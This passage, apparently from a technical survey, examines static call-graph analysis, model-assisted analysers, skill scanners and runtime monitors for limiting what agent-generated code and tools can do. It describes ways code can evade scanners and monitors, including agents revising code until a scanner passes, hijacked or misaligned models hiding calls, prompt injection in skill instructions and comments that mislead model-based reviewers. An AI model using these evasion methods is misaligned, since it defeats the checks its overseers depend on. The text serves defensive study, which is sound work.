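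Training an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on recorded call graphs from other programs raised its precision from 41.9% to 80.7% and its recall from 52.8% to 63.6%. Some of the gain in precision may come from learning to leave out branches that a test run wouldn't take, which would make the model worse for an audit.

### Filling an analyser's gaps

A conventional analysis can fail because it lacks a single fact. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes a call in Quivr, an AI application, that returns untrusted data. Two analysers, Joern and CodeQL, couldn't identify the call's target, so they lost track of the data. When the researchers rewrote the call to make its target explicit, both tools tracked the data. The researchers already knew the target, but in other programs a language model might be able to suggest it.

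Models can also label sensitive operations. According to *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), CodeQL's collection of such operations already includes AI-generated entries. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who studied OpenClaw's security notices, have so far only proposed giving a model a notice, the vulnerable code and the fix, and having it draft a Semgrep or CodeQL rule.

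*Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system, FACET, which resolves calls through function pointers in C. In the web server nginx, for example, three fields of a struct hold functions of the same type. For a call through one of these fields, Andersen's analysis finds no targets because it loses track of the values before they reach the field. Matching types gives all 41 functions stored in the three fields. FACET reads the tables in the source code that fill the fields and finds the 25 functions stored in the field used in the call.

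When this kind of evidence isn't enough, FACET gives a language model a list of candidate functions and has it mark each one yes or no, so the model can't invent a function. Across 14 C programs, average recall against recorded calls was 77% before FACET's changes, 94.5% with its rules alone, and 98.4% with the rules and the model.

### Adding calls and removing them

Let $S$ be an analyser's list, $T$ the functions that the program could really call, and $M$ a set of functions that a model names. If $S$ is sound, adding $M$ keeps it sound:

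$$T \subseteq S \subseteq S \cup M.$$

A wrong addition costs some precision but can't hide a call. Removing $M$ from a sound list keeps it sound only if

$$M \cap T = \emptyset,$$

which means that the model has to be right about every function it removes. If it removes 1,000 functions and is right 99% of the time, ten real calls disappear. (Additions won't make an unsound list sound unless they include every missing function, which nobody can check without knowing $T$.)

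FACET produces two call graphs for this reason. The first keeps every call in the original graph and adds only calls that the tables in the code support, without using the model's output. The second also applies additions and removals from the model and from less certain rules. It lost 14 calls that the recordings had shown to be real, all of which the first graph kept. The lost calls were at 12 call sites, and the model's removals caused the losses at ten of them.

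FACET also blocks the model's changes at call sites where FACET's rules have already narrowed the list to one or two targets. At sites with recorded calls, it blocked 23 of the model's removals, 20 of which would have deleted a real call.

However, removals make the list short enough to use. With the model's help, the number of reported calls that no recording had confirmed fell from 21,101 to 6,828. Reviewers read the code behind those 6,828 and judged that 37% could happen. They didn't check the removed calls, so some of those may have been possible too.

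A model's answer can also remove possible calls while appearing to add information. Suppose an analyser marks `getattr(tools, name)(topic)` as unresolved, with three possible tools, and a model guesses `search_web`. If the guess replaces the mark, the other two tools are lost. It is safer to keep the mark and record the guess beside it. Labels can also add or remove results. Labelling a function "network" adds an effect, but marking it `SAFE` in Capslock removes anything reached through it. AgentRaft's filter also removes results, because it discards pairs of tools on a model's judgement.

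### Letting a sound analysis decide

Sometimes a scanner produces hundreds of warnings, most of them false, and an auditor needs to dismiss the false ones. Dismissing a warning means claiming that no run of the program can trigger the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system in which a model prepares the analysis but doesn't decide the result.

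The decision comes from abstract interpretation, which runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. Here is a simplified version of a real bug in an Android driver (code that operates a device):

```c
int items[16];
long v = user_value;
if (v > 16) return;
int n = v;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = user_items[i];
```

The loop can write past the end of the array even though the check seems to prevent this, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers missed the bug. Abstract interpretation starts with `v` as any 64-bit number. After the check, `v` is at most 16 but could still be a huge negative number. Storing it in the 32-bit variable `n` keeps only the last 32 bits, so $-(2^{32} - 17)$ becomes 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end of the array, so the analysis can't dismiss the warning.

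EVIDENT uses an existing analyser, Frama-C/Eva. Running it precisely on the whole Linux kernel would be impractical, so the language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the objects the driver expects and calls the relevant function. But the harness can hide a bug. If the model limits `v` to values from 0 to 16 because normal users send such values, Eva will miss any error that other values cause.

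EVIDENT guards against this by making the model leave numeric inputs free to take any value of their type. It then checks that the harness doesn't narrow those ranges afterwards, that Eva reaches the operation in the warning, and that the harness doesn't bypass part of the reported path. If a check fails, the model can revise the harness, but the warning stays if the model can't fix the harness.

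The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with BugLens and Codex, which both let the model decide. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

| System | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
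| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| EVIDENT without checks, model chooses input values | 116 | 9 |
| EVIDENT, model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |

EVIDENT has the lowest overall accuracy of the first four, at 71% compared with 73% to 76.5% for the others. But accuracy gives a dismissed bug and a remaining false alarm equal weight, which an auditor wouldn't do.

For the last row, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the finished harnesses, Eva's results and the kernel source, and let it decide which alarms to dismiss. It dismissed fewer false alarms than Eva did, and it also dismissed four real bugs. In three cases it got C's integer arithmetic wrong, and in the fourth it disregarded an alarm that Eva had raised.

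With three other models, EVIDENT also dismissed none of the 40 bugs, though it dismissed fewer false alarms. However, 0 out of 40 is statistically consistent with a true rate of dismissing real bugs of up to about 7%. The researchers also debugged the three checks on the same 200 warnings, though with harnesses written by a different model. The checks don't prove that a harness preserves every relevant run, and they assume that the model follows its instructions, which it may not do if someone has planted text in the code to manipulate it.

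EVIDENT deals with memory and integer errors rather than lists of calls. A model could perhaps write a similar harness for a tool that normally runs inside a framework, so that a points-to analysis could list the tool's calls. The same danger would arise, because the analysis would miss any calls inside a callback that the harness failed to connect. At about ten minutes per warning, this method is also far too slow to check snippets while an agent waits.

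### Grading evidence when there is no proof

Some questions have no analysis that can settle them, for example because a library's source code is unavailable. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, propose a way to organise what a model can find out from documentation, security notices and similar material. Their method breaks a question into smaller claims and grades the evidence for and against each one. The grade is a pair from

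$$\{\bot, w, s\} \times \{\bot, w, s\},$$

where $\bot$ means no evidence, $w$ weak and $s$ strong. For example, $(w, s)$ means weak support and strong refutation.

Their worked example is a program that reads a payment request, checks its signature and makes the transfer, using two invented libraries without source code. The model first reads the documentation of the library that parses the request and finds weak support for the claim that this library is safe, so the grade is $(w, \bot)$. Later, the claim that all the parts work safely together starts to look doubtful, so the model is asked a narrower question about the parsing library. This time the model finds strong evidence against the claim that the library is safe, and the grade becomes $(w, s)$.

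New evidence can raise either half of a grade but never lower it. Each claim can therefore change at most four times, so the seven claims in the example can change at most 28 times, and the process must end. Points-to analysis reaches a fixed point for the same reason. Because grades never fall, a mistaken "strong" is permanent, although evidence on the other side can still accumulate.

Mitchell and Wang describe this as work in progress, without an implementation or experimental evaluation. If it works, an auditor might use it for a remote MCP server whose code they can't see. The grades would show which claims about the server most need checking. But even strong support wouldn't prove that a tool never sends email, so the auditor should still treat the tool's effects as unresolved.

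## What if the generated code is shaped to mislead the analysis?

Most of the recall figures so far come from programs whose authors weren't trying to fool an analyser. An auditor can't safely assume this about code from an agent. The agent may have accidentally written code that is hard to analyse, or revised its code until a scanner reported no problems, or someone may want to hide a call from the analysis.

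### Accident, repeated revision and intent

Generated code can hide a call even when it isn't shaped to mislead, for example when a model writes `getattr(tools, name)(topic)` because it is short. Dynamic features like this already lower static analysis's recall on ordinary human code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a test of three established scanners on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. The scanners missed 32% to 42% of the vulnerable skills, and none detected any prompt injection. The test counted vulnerabilities rather than calls, so it gives only a rough idea of what a call graph would miss.

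Repeated revision can hide a call even if nobody intends it. Suppose a scanner flags a call to `subprocess.run`, and the agent's instructions are to get the code past the scanner. The agent may remove the call, or it may stumble on a version in which the scanner no longer recognises it. Both versions pass. If every revision still makes the call, and each independently has a 5% chance of taking a form that the scanner misses, the chance that at least one of 20 revisions passes is

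$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a related experiment in which Alexopoulos and others hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from language-model reviewers by repeatedly refining the descriptions attached to code changes. This deliberate attack on the text around the code is evidence that repeated attempts can defeat a fixed reviewer, but it doesn't measure how often an agent does so by accident.

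Code that deliberately hides a call could come from a malicious tool author, a model hijacked by prompt injection, or a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The studies below are about malicious authors and apply only partly to models. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) had a model write 3,757 malicious skills, 3,214 of which worked as intended when an agent ran them in a sandbox. But the researchers chose a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and told it what to write. So a model can produce working malicious skills, but the experiment gives no estimate of how often a hijacked or misaligned model would try.

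### Why average recall doesn't bound the worst case

Let $r(p)$ be a tool's recall on the program $p$, and let $P$ be the mix of programs in a test set. Researchers usually report the average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}[\,r(p)\,],$$

but a hostile author cares about the minimum, $\min_p r(p)$. A tool that finds every call in 90% of programs and no calls in the other 10% has an average recall of 90%. On a program from that 10%, its recall is zero. The author doesn't even have to understand the tool. If they can run it themselves and try programs at random from the same mix, they will need ten attempts on average.

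Guo and colleagues' benchmark contains a real case of this. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that the researchers had collected from public sources. The average hides large differences:

| What the skill does | Skills | VirusTotal's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Installs malware | 609 | 99.3% |
| Steals credentials | 33 | 9.1% |
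| Sends out data | 18 | 16.7% |
| Gains extra privileges | 15 | 6.7% |

The last three groups are small (9.1% is 3 skills out of 33), but their difference from the first is far too large to be chance. VirusTotal's average recall depends on how common each of the four kinds of attack is, which attackers decide. It would be 33% if the four kinds were equally common, and about 9% if every attacker switched to stealing credentials.

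VirusTotal's recall on the full benchmark, which adds the model-written skills and a few from other tools' test suites, was only 21.6%. Its recall could be even lower next year.

### How well do scanners detect malicious skills?

Guo and colleagues tested 12 configurations of skill scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. A scanner of this kind judges whether a skill is malicious, which is a different task from listing the functions it may call. Here are six of the results:

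| Scanner | Method | Recall | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco, static mode | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus programs | 21.6% | 4 |

Scanners that use a model can compare a skill's instructions with its code, which helps them find more attacks but also leads them to flag many harmless skills that install helpers or run commands. AI-Infra-Guard's recall was 99.2% on attacks in code but 74.8% on attacks in the instructions. The paper's abstract says the strongest scanner also collapses on instruction attacks, but the detailed results list Sentry's recall on them as 97.6%.

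Even Sentry's result would leave a registry with many false alarms to review. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that rate, 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones. Sentry would catch about 157 of them and wrongly flag about 23,400 other skills, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the benign skills in the test were among the most downloaded and may do more than typical ones. The share of malicious skills also varies widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that a single campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, about 20% of its total. At 20%, roughly half of Sentry's alarms would be real.

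Other tests had similar results. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best static scanner, excluding the developers' own, flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection and found that existing scanners reduced false alarms only by missing many more attacks.

Liu and colleagues' count of 157 malicious skills is a lower bound because their method could miss malicious code that didn't run during testing. They searched all the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, ran each of the 4,287 matching candidates in a sandbox for up to a minute at a time, and reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. In a sample of 413 candidates that the sandbox runs hadn't confirmed, 93.2% contained triggers that never fired. It is unclear how many of those triggers would do harm, so the true number of malicious candidates could be a few hundred or several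 thousand.

Only 15 of the 157 skills (9.5%) disguised their code, but disguise may be more common than that, because a well-disguised skill might match none of the 14 patterns and never become a candidate. Attackers also had the easier option of using the written instructions. Of the 632 vulnerabilities in these skills, 84.2% were in those instructions and 8.5% were in executable code, so even a perfect call graph of the scripts would miss most of them.

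An attack can also be split across files so that no single file reveals it. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that steals credentials using its instructions, a settings file and a script together. The paper's system, which connects operations across files, flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious.

### What soundness changes

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) is an early account of how hostile code can evade static analysis. It describes a tool that rewrites compiled programs so that an analyser can't determine certain constants, including the ones that decide where the program jumps next. After the tool rewrote three known worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves), neither virus scanners nor a more advanced static detector recognised them. The paper also proves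 that finding the exact values can be as hard as 3SAT, a logic problem with no known method that is fast in every case.

Moser and colleagues conclude that these limits matter less for finding bugs in benign programs than for analysing code designed to resist analysis. In *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) similarly consider taint analysis robust for defending benign software but full of difficulties when the software itself may be malicious.

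However, an analysis doesn't need exact values to be sound. If it can't tell where a program jumps, it can over-approximate by assuming that the program may jump anywhere. For a set of programs $L$ that the analyser covers, soundness means

$$T(p) \subseteq S(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in L,$$

where $T(p)$ is the set of functions that $p$ could call and $S(p)$ is the reported list. This holds for every program in $L$, no matter who wrote it or how many versions they tried. In the example with three tools, a hostile author can force the analyser to report all three and reduce its precision to one third. They can't write a program in $L$ that calls `send_email` without `send_email` appearing on the list.

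They can also write a program that takes very long to analyse. If the analyser runs out of time, its unfinished sets may omit a function the program can call, so it has to reject the program instead of reporting partial results.

The guarantee covers only programs in $L$, so a hostile author will write code outside it. If an analyser silently treats `eval` as doing nothing, for example, its guarantee does not cover programs that use `eval`. A checker must therefore confirm that a program is in $L$ before relying on the list of functions it may call. It should do this with an allowlist of language constructs, and refuse any construct it has no rule for.

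### Names and comments

A comment has no effect on a call graph. An author can write "this function only reads the cache" above a function that sends email, and the graph will still have its edge to `send_email`. Renaming the function to `read_cache` changes the label on a node but not what the node calls. (If a program looks functions up by name while it runs, renaming one can change its behaviour, and the analyser must account for that as for any other change.)

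A language model also reads names and comments, which may influence its answer. According to *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), misleading names can cause models to give wrong answers with high confidence. The evidence on comments is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* describes an attack, ALIBI, that used comments with invented safety claims to get past model-based detectors. It also describes a benchmark of 100 samples in which hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

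Text outside the code can also affect a model's analysis. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different surrounding information, such as whether its author was a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Recall and false alarms shifted between the reassuring and alarming versions by an average of 33.2% when the wording of the task changed, 23.5% when an earlier verdict on the code changed, and 18.4% when the author's reputation changed. The alarming versions made the models more likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

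A checker can remove some of this influence before a model sees the code. *SPLASH* (2026) describes an auditing method that blanks out every comment but keeps the line breaks, so line numbers still match. In the ALIBI experiments, separating the code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. A checker can't remove a skill's instructions in the same way, because the agent will follow them and the reviewer has to read them. All 82 hidden malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) paired a harmless cover story with a concealed purpose.

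### Refusing and asking for a rewrite

The main response to misleading code, as with unclear snippets, is to refuse any program with an unresolved call and ask for another version. This rule applies whether the author is hostile, careless or simply uses `getattr` often.

Moser and colleagues considered a similar rule for malware detection, which would flag any program that shows signs of disguise. They pointed out that it would raise false alarms, because companies also disguise legitimate software to protect their intellectual property. Refusal would also mean a lot of rewriting for old human-written code. If an application has 2,000 unresolved calls and a programmer needs half an hour to rewrite and test each one, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about six months for one person. The changes may also break something that customers rely on.

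A false alarm on a new snippet causes only a short delay, because no customers depend on it yet, nobody needs to keep its workings secret, and the model can rewrite it in seconds.

To estimate the total delay, let $q$ be the share of snippets that the checker refuses at first, $s$ the chance that a rewrite passes, and $k$ the largest number of rewrites allowed. The average number of rewrites per snippet is

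$$q \cdot \frac{1 - (1-s)^k}{s},$$

and the share of snippets still refused at the end is $q(1-s)^k$. The following numbers are illustrative. They assume a task with 100 snippets, at most three rewrites of each, and ten seconds to write and check a new version.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at first | 5 | 40 |
| Chance that a rewrite passes | 80% | 50% |
| Rewrites | 6.2 | 70 |
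| Added time | about 1 minute | about 12 minutes |
| Still refused after three rewrites | 0.04 | 5 |

A person would have to look at about one snippet every 25 tasks in the favourable case and five per task in the unfavourable case, where they would probably soon approve them without reading. TACIT's retry rates, all below 8%, are closer to the favourable case, though they come from a typed language and from models that weren't trying to cause trouble. A hijacked model could submit unclear code to waste time, which is one reason to limit the number of rewrites.

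This reply depends on a sound analysis. If the checker is unsound, asking for rewrites until one passes is the same process as the 20 revisions above, and each attempt is another chance to hide a call. More attempts can't remove a real call from a sound checker's list, so it is safe to tell the model exactly why its code failed.

### Where refusal can still fail

An analyser's list can be wrong because of its assumptions about libraries. A mistaken label, such as a wrong `SAFE` in Capslock, hides a function's effects from the checker. A label that was right for one version has the same effect if the agent installs another. Attackers already do something similar. Of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 607 (86.3%) contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. An analyser that read only the skill's own files could describe those files correctly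 and still miss the malware.

The checker should treat calls into a library that nobody has analysed as unresolved, and record exactly which library version each label describes. It should also refuse commands that install any library or version that hasn't been analysed. This blocks useful libraries along with harmful ones, and somebody has to spend time approving new versions.

A program can also do harm with functions that the policy permits. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a static scanner on 16 kinds of attack. The scanner detected 93% of the skills that sent data out, but none of the 11 that damaged the user's computer with ordinary functions for deleting files and changing permissions. With only 11 samples, the true detection rate could be as high as about 24%. Harmless cleanup scripts use the same functions but differ in which files they delete. When the researchers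 ran the scanner on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills, the highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools.

A sound call list would include the deletion function in all 11 cases. The auditor would know that the skill can delete files, but not whether it will delete temporary files or someone's photographs. If the policy permits the function, the checker will run the skill. A developer can reduce the danger by replacing the general function with one that deletes only files the agent created during the task. Email is harder to restrict, because the agent may need to write to anyone.

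The analyser may also have bugs. A proof of soundness usually covers the analysis method, not all the code that implements it. Suppose a bug makes an analyser miss a call in one program out of 10,000. Ordinary users may never notice, but a hostile author with a copy of the analyser can test thousands of programs and keep one whose call it misses. The analyser must also follow the same language rules as the interpreter, so an analyser written for one version of Python may be wrong about the next.

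Testers can look for such bugs by running many programs and comparing the calls they observe with the lists. A checker can also combine two separately written analysers with lists $S_1$ and $S_2$. If at least one of them is right about a program, then

$$T \subseteq S_1 \cup S_2.$$

When two analysers check the code, a hostile author needs a program in which both miss the same call. If each analyser misses the call in one program out of 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in one program out of 100 million. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because people who write analysers tend to overlook the same unusual language features. Using both analysers also causes more refusals, since each will fail to resolve some calls that the other can.

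## How can the list be enforced while the code runs?

Two analysers can still miss the same call, but the missed call does no harm if the program can't make it. A developer can load the analyser's list into a monitor, which is software that intercepts each call before it runs. The monitor then allows the calls on the list, and blocks and records all others.

### From a list to a limit

Suppose the running example takes `choice` from a web page, so the analysis lists `search_web` and `read_file`. The snippet gets no direct access to the tools. Instead, each tool call in it sends a request to a monitor, which runs code like this:

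```python
permitted = {"search_web", "read_file"}

def handle(name, arguments):
    if name not in permitted:
        record("blocked", name, arguments)
        raise PermissionError(name)
    record("allowed", name, arguments)
    return registry[name](*arguments)
```

Suppose the snippet also contains the two lines that read a name from `next.txt` and call `getattr(tools, name)(topic)`, and the analysis ignores them. If the file contains `send_email`, the monitor still blocks the call. So the list doesn't have to be sound to prevent the email, as long as it omits `send_email` and the snippet can't bypass the monitor.

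The monitor should run in a separate process, because a snippet in the same Python process could add `send_email` to `permitted`. A sandbox must also block the snippet's own network access, or the snippet could import `smtplib` and send the email without using the tool.

The tools' own code needs limits too. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports that approving a call to a local MCP server typically gives the server's whole process broad access to the user's files. Of the 4,806 servers examined, 787 (16.4%) could use the file system although their stated function had nothing to do with files. Checking the name `search_web` against the list doesn't stop such a server from reading a password file.

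A monitor can't tell an attack from a gap in the analysis. If the user wants the summary emailed and has put `send_email` in the file for that purpose, the monitor still blocks the call and the snippet fails. Without enforcement, the email would have gone out and nobody would have noticed the gap. Suppose a run needs 20 functions and the analysis finds each with probability 98%, independently of the others. The chance that the monitor blocks none of them is

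$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67,$$

so about one run in three would break.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, had a language model read the source of MCP servers and write a list of permissions for each, which a container then enforces. On 48 servers, the model's lists agreed with handwritten ones on 787 of 816 decisions. But 23 of the 29 differences were permissions that the model had left out, and those servers could fail when they needed them. (The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from the servers' developers, and appears to rest on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, since most of the 96 developers didn't reply.)

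Over-approximation can permit functions that the code doesn't need. In the original snippet, `choice` is always `"find"`, so no run needs `read_file`. If the list includes `read_file` anyway, the snippet works normally, but anyone who can write `read_file` into `next.txt` can use the unneeded permission. If $N$ is the set of functions that legitimate runs need and $P$ is the permitted set, the monitor wrongly blocks the functions in $N \setminus P$ and allows the unneeded ones in $P \setminus N$.

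### System-call filters

On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can block system calls that a program doesn't need, such as those that start other programs. *SYSPART* (2023) describes how an earlier tool, SysFilter, automates this. SysFilter builds the call graph of a compiled program, collects the system calls reachable in it, and adds code that installs a filter that blocks the rest when the program loads. The program can't restore a blocked call later, so an attacker who takes it over can't remove the filter, but the list has to include every system call the program will need until it exits.

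A filter meant for every program has to be loose. Docker, which runs programs in containers, blocks only 43 of more than 350 system calls by default, according to *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's tool, also called B-Side, makes a separate list of system calls for each compiled program.

B-Side has to solve much the same problem as an analyser that reads an agent's dispatcher. Every system call goes through the same machine instruction, and a number in the processor determines which call it is. B-Side searches backwards from each such instruction to find where the program sets the number. Many libraries put the instruction inside one function that takes the number as an argument, so a simple search finds every number any caller might pass. B-Side tries to recognise these functions and start its search from the places that call them instead.

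On six widely used programs, including the web server Nginx, B-Side's lists contained every system call the programs made during their test suites. SysFilter and another older tool, Chestnut, each missed some. B-Side's average F1 score was 0.81, which with 100% recall implies a precision of about 68%. So roughly a third of the permitted calls never occurred in the tests, though some may be needed in cases the tests didn't cover.

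The researchers also ran the three tools on 557 programs from Debian, a version of Linux:

| Tool | Programs analysed | Average system calls listed |
|---|---|---|
| B-Side | 441 | 43 |
| SysFilter | 109 | 95 |
| Chestnut | 310 | 271 |

The averages are only roughly comparable, because each covers only the programs its tool could analyse. B-Side failed on 21% of programs, mostly because it reached a three-hour limit. Thévenon and colleagues don't claim that B-Side is sound, and a user has to tell it which modules a program may load while running.

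*Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) introduced Chestnut. In an optional second step, Chestnut records a program's system calls during real runs and uses them to loosen or tighten the filter. Loosening it allows needed calls that the first step missed. Tightening it removes unneeded permissions, but the program may later break when it runs a feature that nobody used during the recording.

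System-call filters are too coarse to separate an agent's tools. `search_web` and `send_email` both open network connections, so a filter that allows the first will probably allow the second.

### PickleBall

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many machine-learning models come as pickle files. These files contain instructions that can import and call Python functions while the file loads. An attacker can add a call to `os.system` that runs a shell command on the computer of anyone who loads the model.

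The machine-learning library PyTorch has a loader that permits only a fixed list of functions. Kellas, Li and colleagues (*PickleBall*, 2025) found that this loader rejects at least one model in 15% of 1,426 popular repositories that had models only in pickle format. Their system, PickleBall, instead derives a separate list for each model-loading library from that library's source code.

PickleBall starts from the library's definition of the model's class. It adds that class's subclasses and the types of its attributes, then repeats this for each class it adds until it finds no new ones. It also adds any function that a class specifies for rebuilding its objects. The result is a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of what the file may call. A modified loader enforces both lists.

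Kellas and colleagues compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners that look for forbidden behaviour:

| System | Method | Benign models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models stopped (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 236 | 75 |
| ModelTracer | Denylist | 252 | 44 |
| PyTorch's loader | Fixed allowlist | 157 | 84 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 201 | 84 |

Of the 51 benign models that PickleBall rejected, 44 belonged to two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. These models name their functions inconsistently. For example, a file may refer to a function as `models.common.Conv` when the list has it as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. A monitor that compares names can therefore break a program over a harmless difference in naming.

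PickleBall avoids some failures by delaying the error. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, the loader substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if the placeholder is used. The list for Flair, a text-processing library, omitted several imports that Flair's models contain, but 17 of the 18 models still loaded and gave the same results as usual.

The lists are also longer than necessary. Depending on the library, the test models called between 2 and 11 functions while loading, but the lists permitted 61 to 64. An attacker might be able to combine the permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but the 84 malicious models were not designed to get past PickleBall. The researchers also had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries by hand before their analyser could handle it.

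### Summaries and sandboxes for agent tools

Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, apply the idea to the tools on an MCP server. Here is a simplified version of their main example:

```python
def write_file(path, content):
    send_statistics(len(content))
    save(path, content)
```

The tool's description mentions only writing a file. The researchers' analyser follows data from the tool's inputs to library functions with known effects, and writes a summary they call a synopsis. This tool's synopsis records that `path` and `content` influence a file write and that `content` also influences a network write.

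The server sends the synopsis to the agent program when they connect. Before each tool call, the agent program compares the synopsis with a policy for the current task. If the user is working on secret code and the policy forbids network writes, the agent program refuses to call `write_file`.

A policy may also permit writing, but only in the project folder. The synopsis can't show whether a write will comply because the path isn't known until the call. The tool's developer therefore replaces `save` with a small wrapper, called the sandbox, that takes a set of limits as an extra argument and checks the path against them. The agent program sends new limits with every call, so the same tool can have different permissions for different tasks.

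The agent program doesn't rely on the developer to do this properly. A second pass of the analysis checks that every effect goes through a sandbox and that no code can change the limits along the way. The agent program also needs evidence that the server is running the analysed code. For this, Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware on the server certifies which program is running.

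They built a prototype for tools written in Rust and tested it on three scenarios, each with an intended and a harmful version:

- A user asks the agent to save a key in the project folder and edit a settings file elsewhere. In the harmful version, the model saves the key in the wrong folder.
- A developer works on both public and secret code. In the harmful version, the tool sends out usage statistics.
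- A user has the agent copy a settings file into a project and later publish the project. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

The researchers recorded sessions with two Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
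| Synopsis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Synopsis and sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The synopsis alone blocked the intended version of the first scenario because it couldn't show where the tool would write. The single sandbox also blocked that version because its fixed rules never allow changes to that kind of settings file.

The system's designers tested it on six cases they chose themselves, so the results can't show how often it would fail in use. The researchers also assumed that every call had a correct policy, including whether the settings file contained a key. The test therefore shows that the system can enforce these distinctions once someone has made them, but making them may be harder than enforcing them.

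The analyser can't check what happens inside shell commands, so the prototype runs them in an environment where file changes stay temporary until it has checked them. It also limits which internet domains the commands can contact, but allowing a domain may let an agent publish posts there as well as read them. Adam and colleagues expect that an analyser for Python or JavaScript would have to be more cautious, and so would reject more harmless calls. Because a sandbox may stop a task halfway, they also suggest treating all the calls for one request as a unit that either succeeds completely or changes nothing.

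*Sandlock* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for whole programs. The kernel enforces the fixed rules, and a supervising process handles decisions that depend on runtime values.

### The right function with the wrong arguments

If a user asks the agent to email a report to Ana, `send_email` has to be on the list. A monitor that checks only function names will then also allow an email to a stranger.

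In one AgentBound test, a malicious server's tool description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. Bühler and colleagues couldn't block this because the agent still used a permitted service and only the account had changed. They did block a maps server that secretly switched to an attacker's internet address, because the permission specified which address the server could contact.

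A monitor can check arguments because it has their actual values. For Ana's report, it could permit `send_email` only if the recipient is `ana@example.com`. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, measured how much such checks help. A language model read each user's request and the list of available tools, and wrote down which tools the task should need, any arguments that the request determined, and sometimes an order. Ordinary code then compared recorded tool calls from AgentDojo with this plan:

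| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Tool names | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Names and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Names, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

Checking function names alone stopped most of the attacks. Checking arguments as well nearly halved the number that got through, but doubled the number of harmless tasks with a flagged call. A model wrote these lists, so the figures don't measure static analysis, but they suggest what argument checks can add to a list of names. The recordings come from a 2024 model that was easy to attack. When Shavit tried 20 attacks on a newer model without any defence, none succeeded.

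Many arguments can't be fixed in advance. In Shavit's plans, 61% of the steps left the arguments open. If the user says "email everyone invited to the meeting", the addresses have to come from the calendar, so the monitor would need labels like CaMeL's to check them. An email to the right person can also contain text that shouldn't be sent. A monitor can search for text that looks like a card number, but it will have trouble detecting a secret that the model has paraphrased.

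### What should an audit record hold?

Suppose a customer's data leaks and an auditor has to find out, months later, whether the agent could have emailed it. By then the snippet may be gone and the tools may have changed. The developer should have kept a record like this one for the snippet with the `getattr` line:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact code version | Hashes of the snippet, the tools, their settings and the libraries, plus the analyser's version |
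| List | `search_web`, `read_file` |
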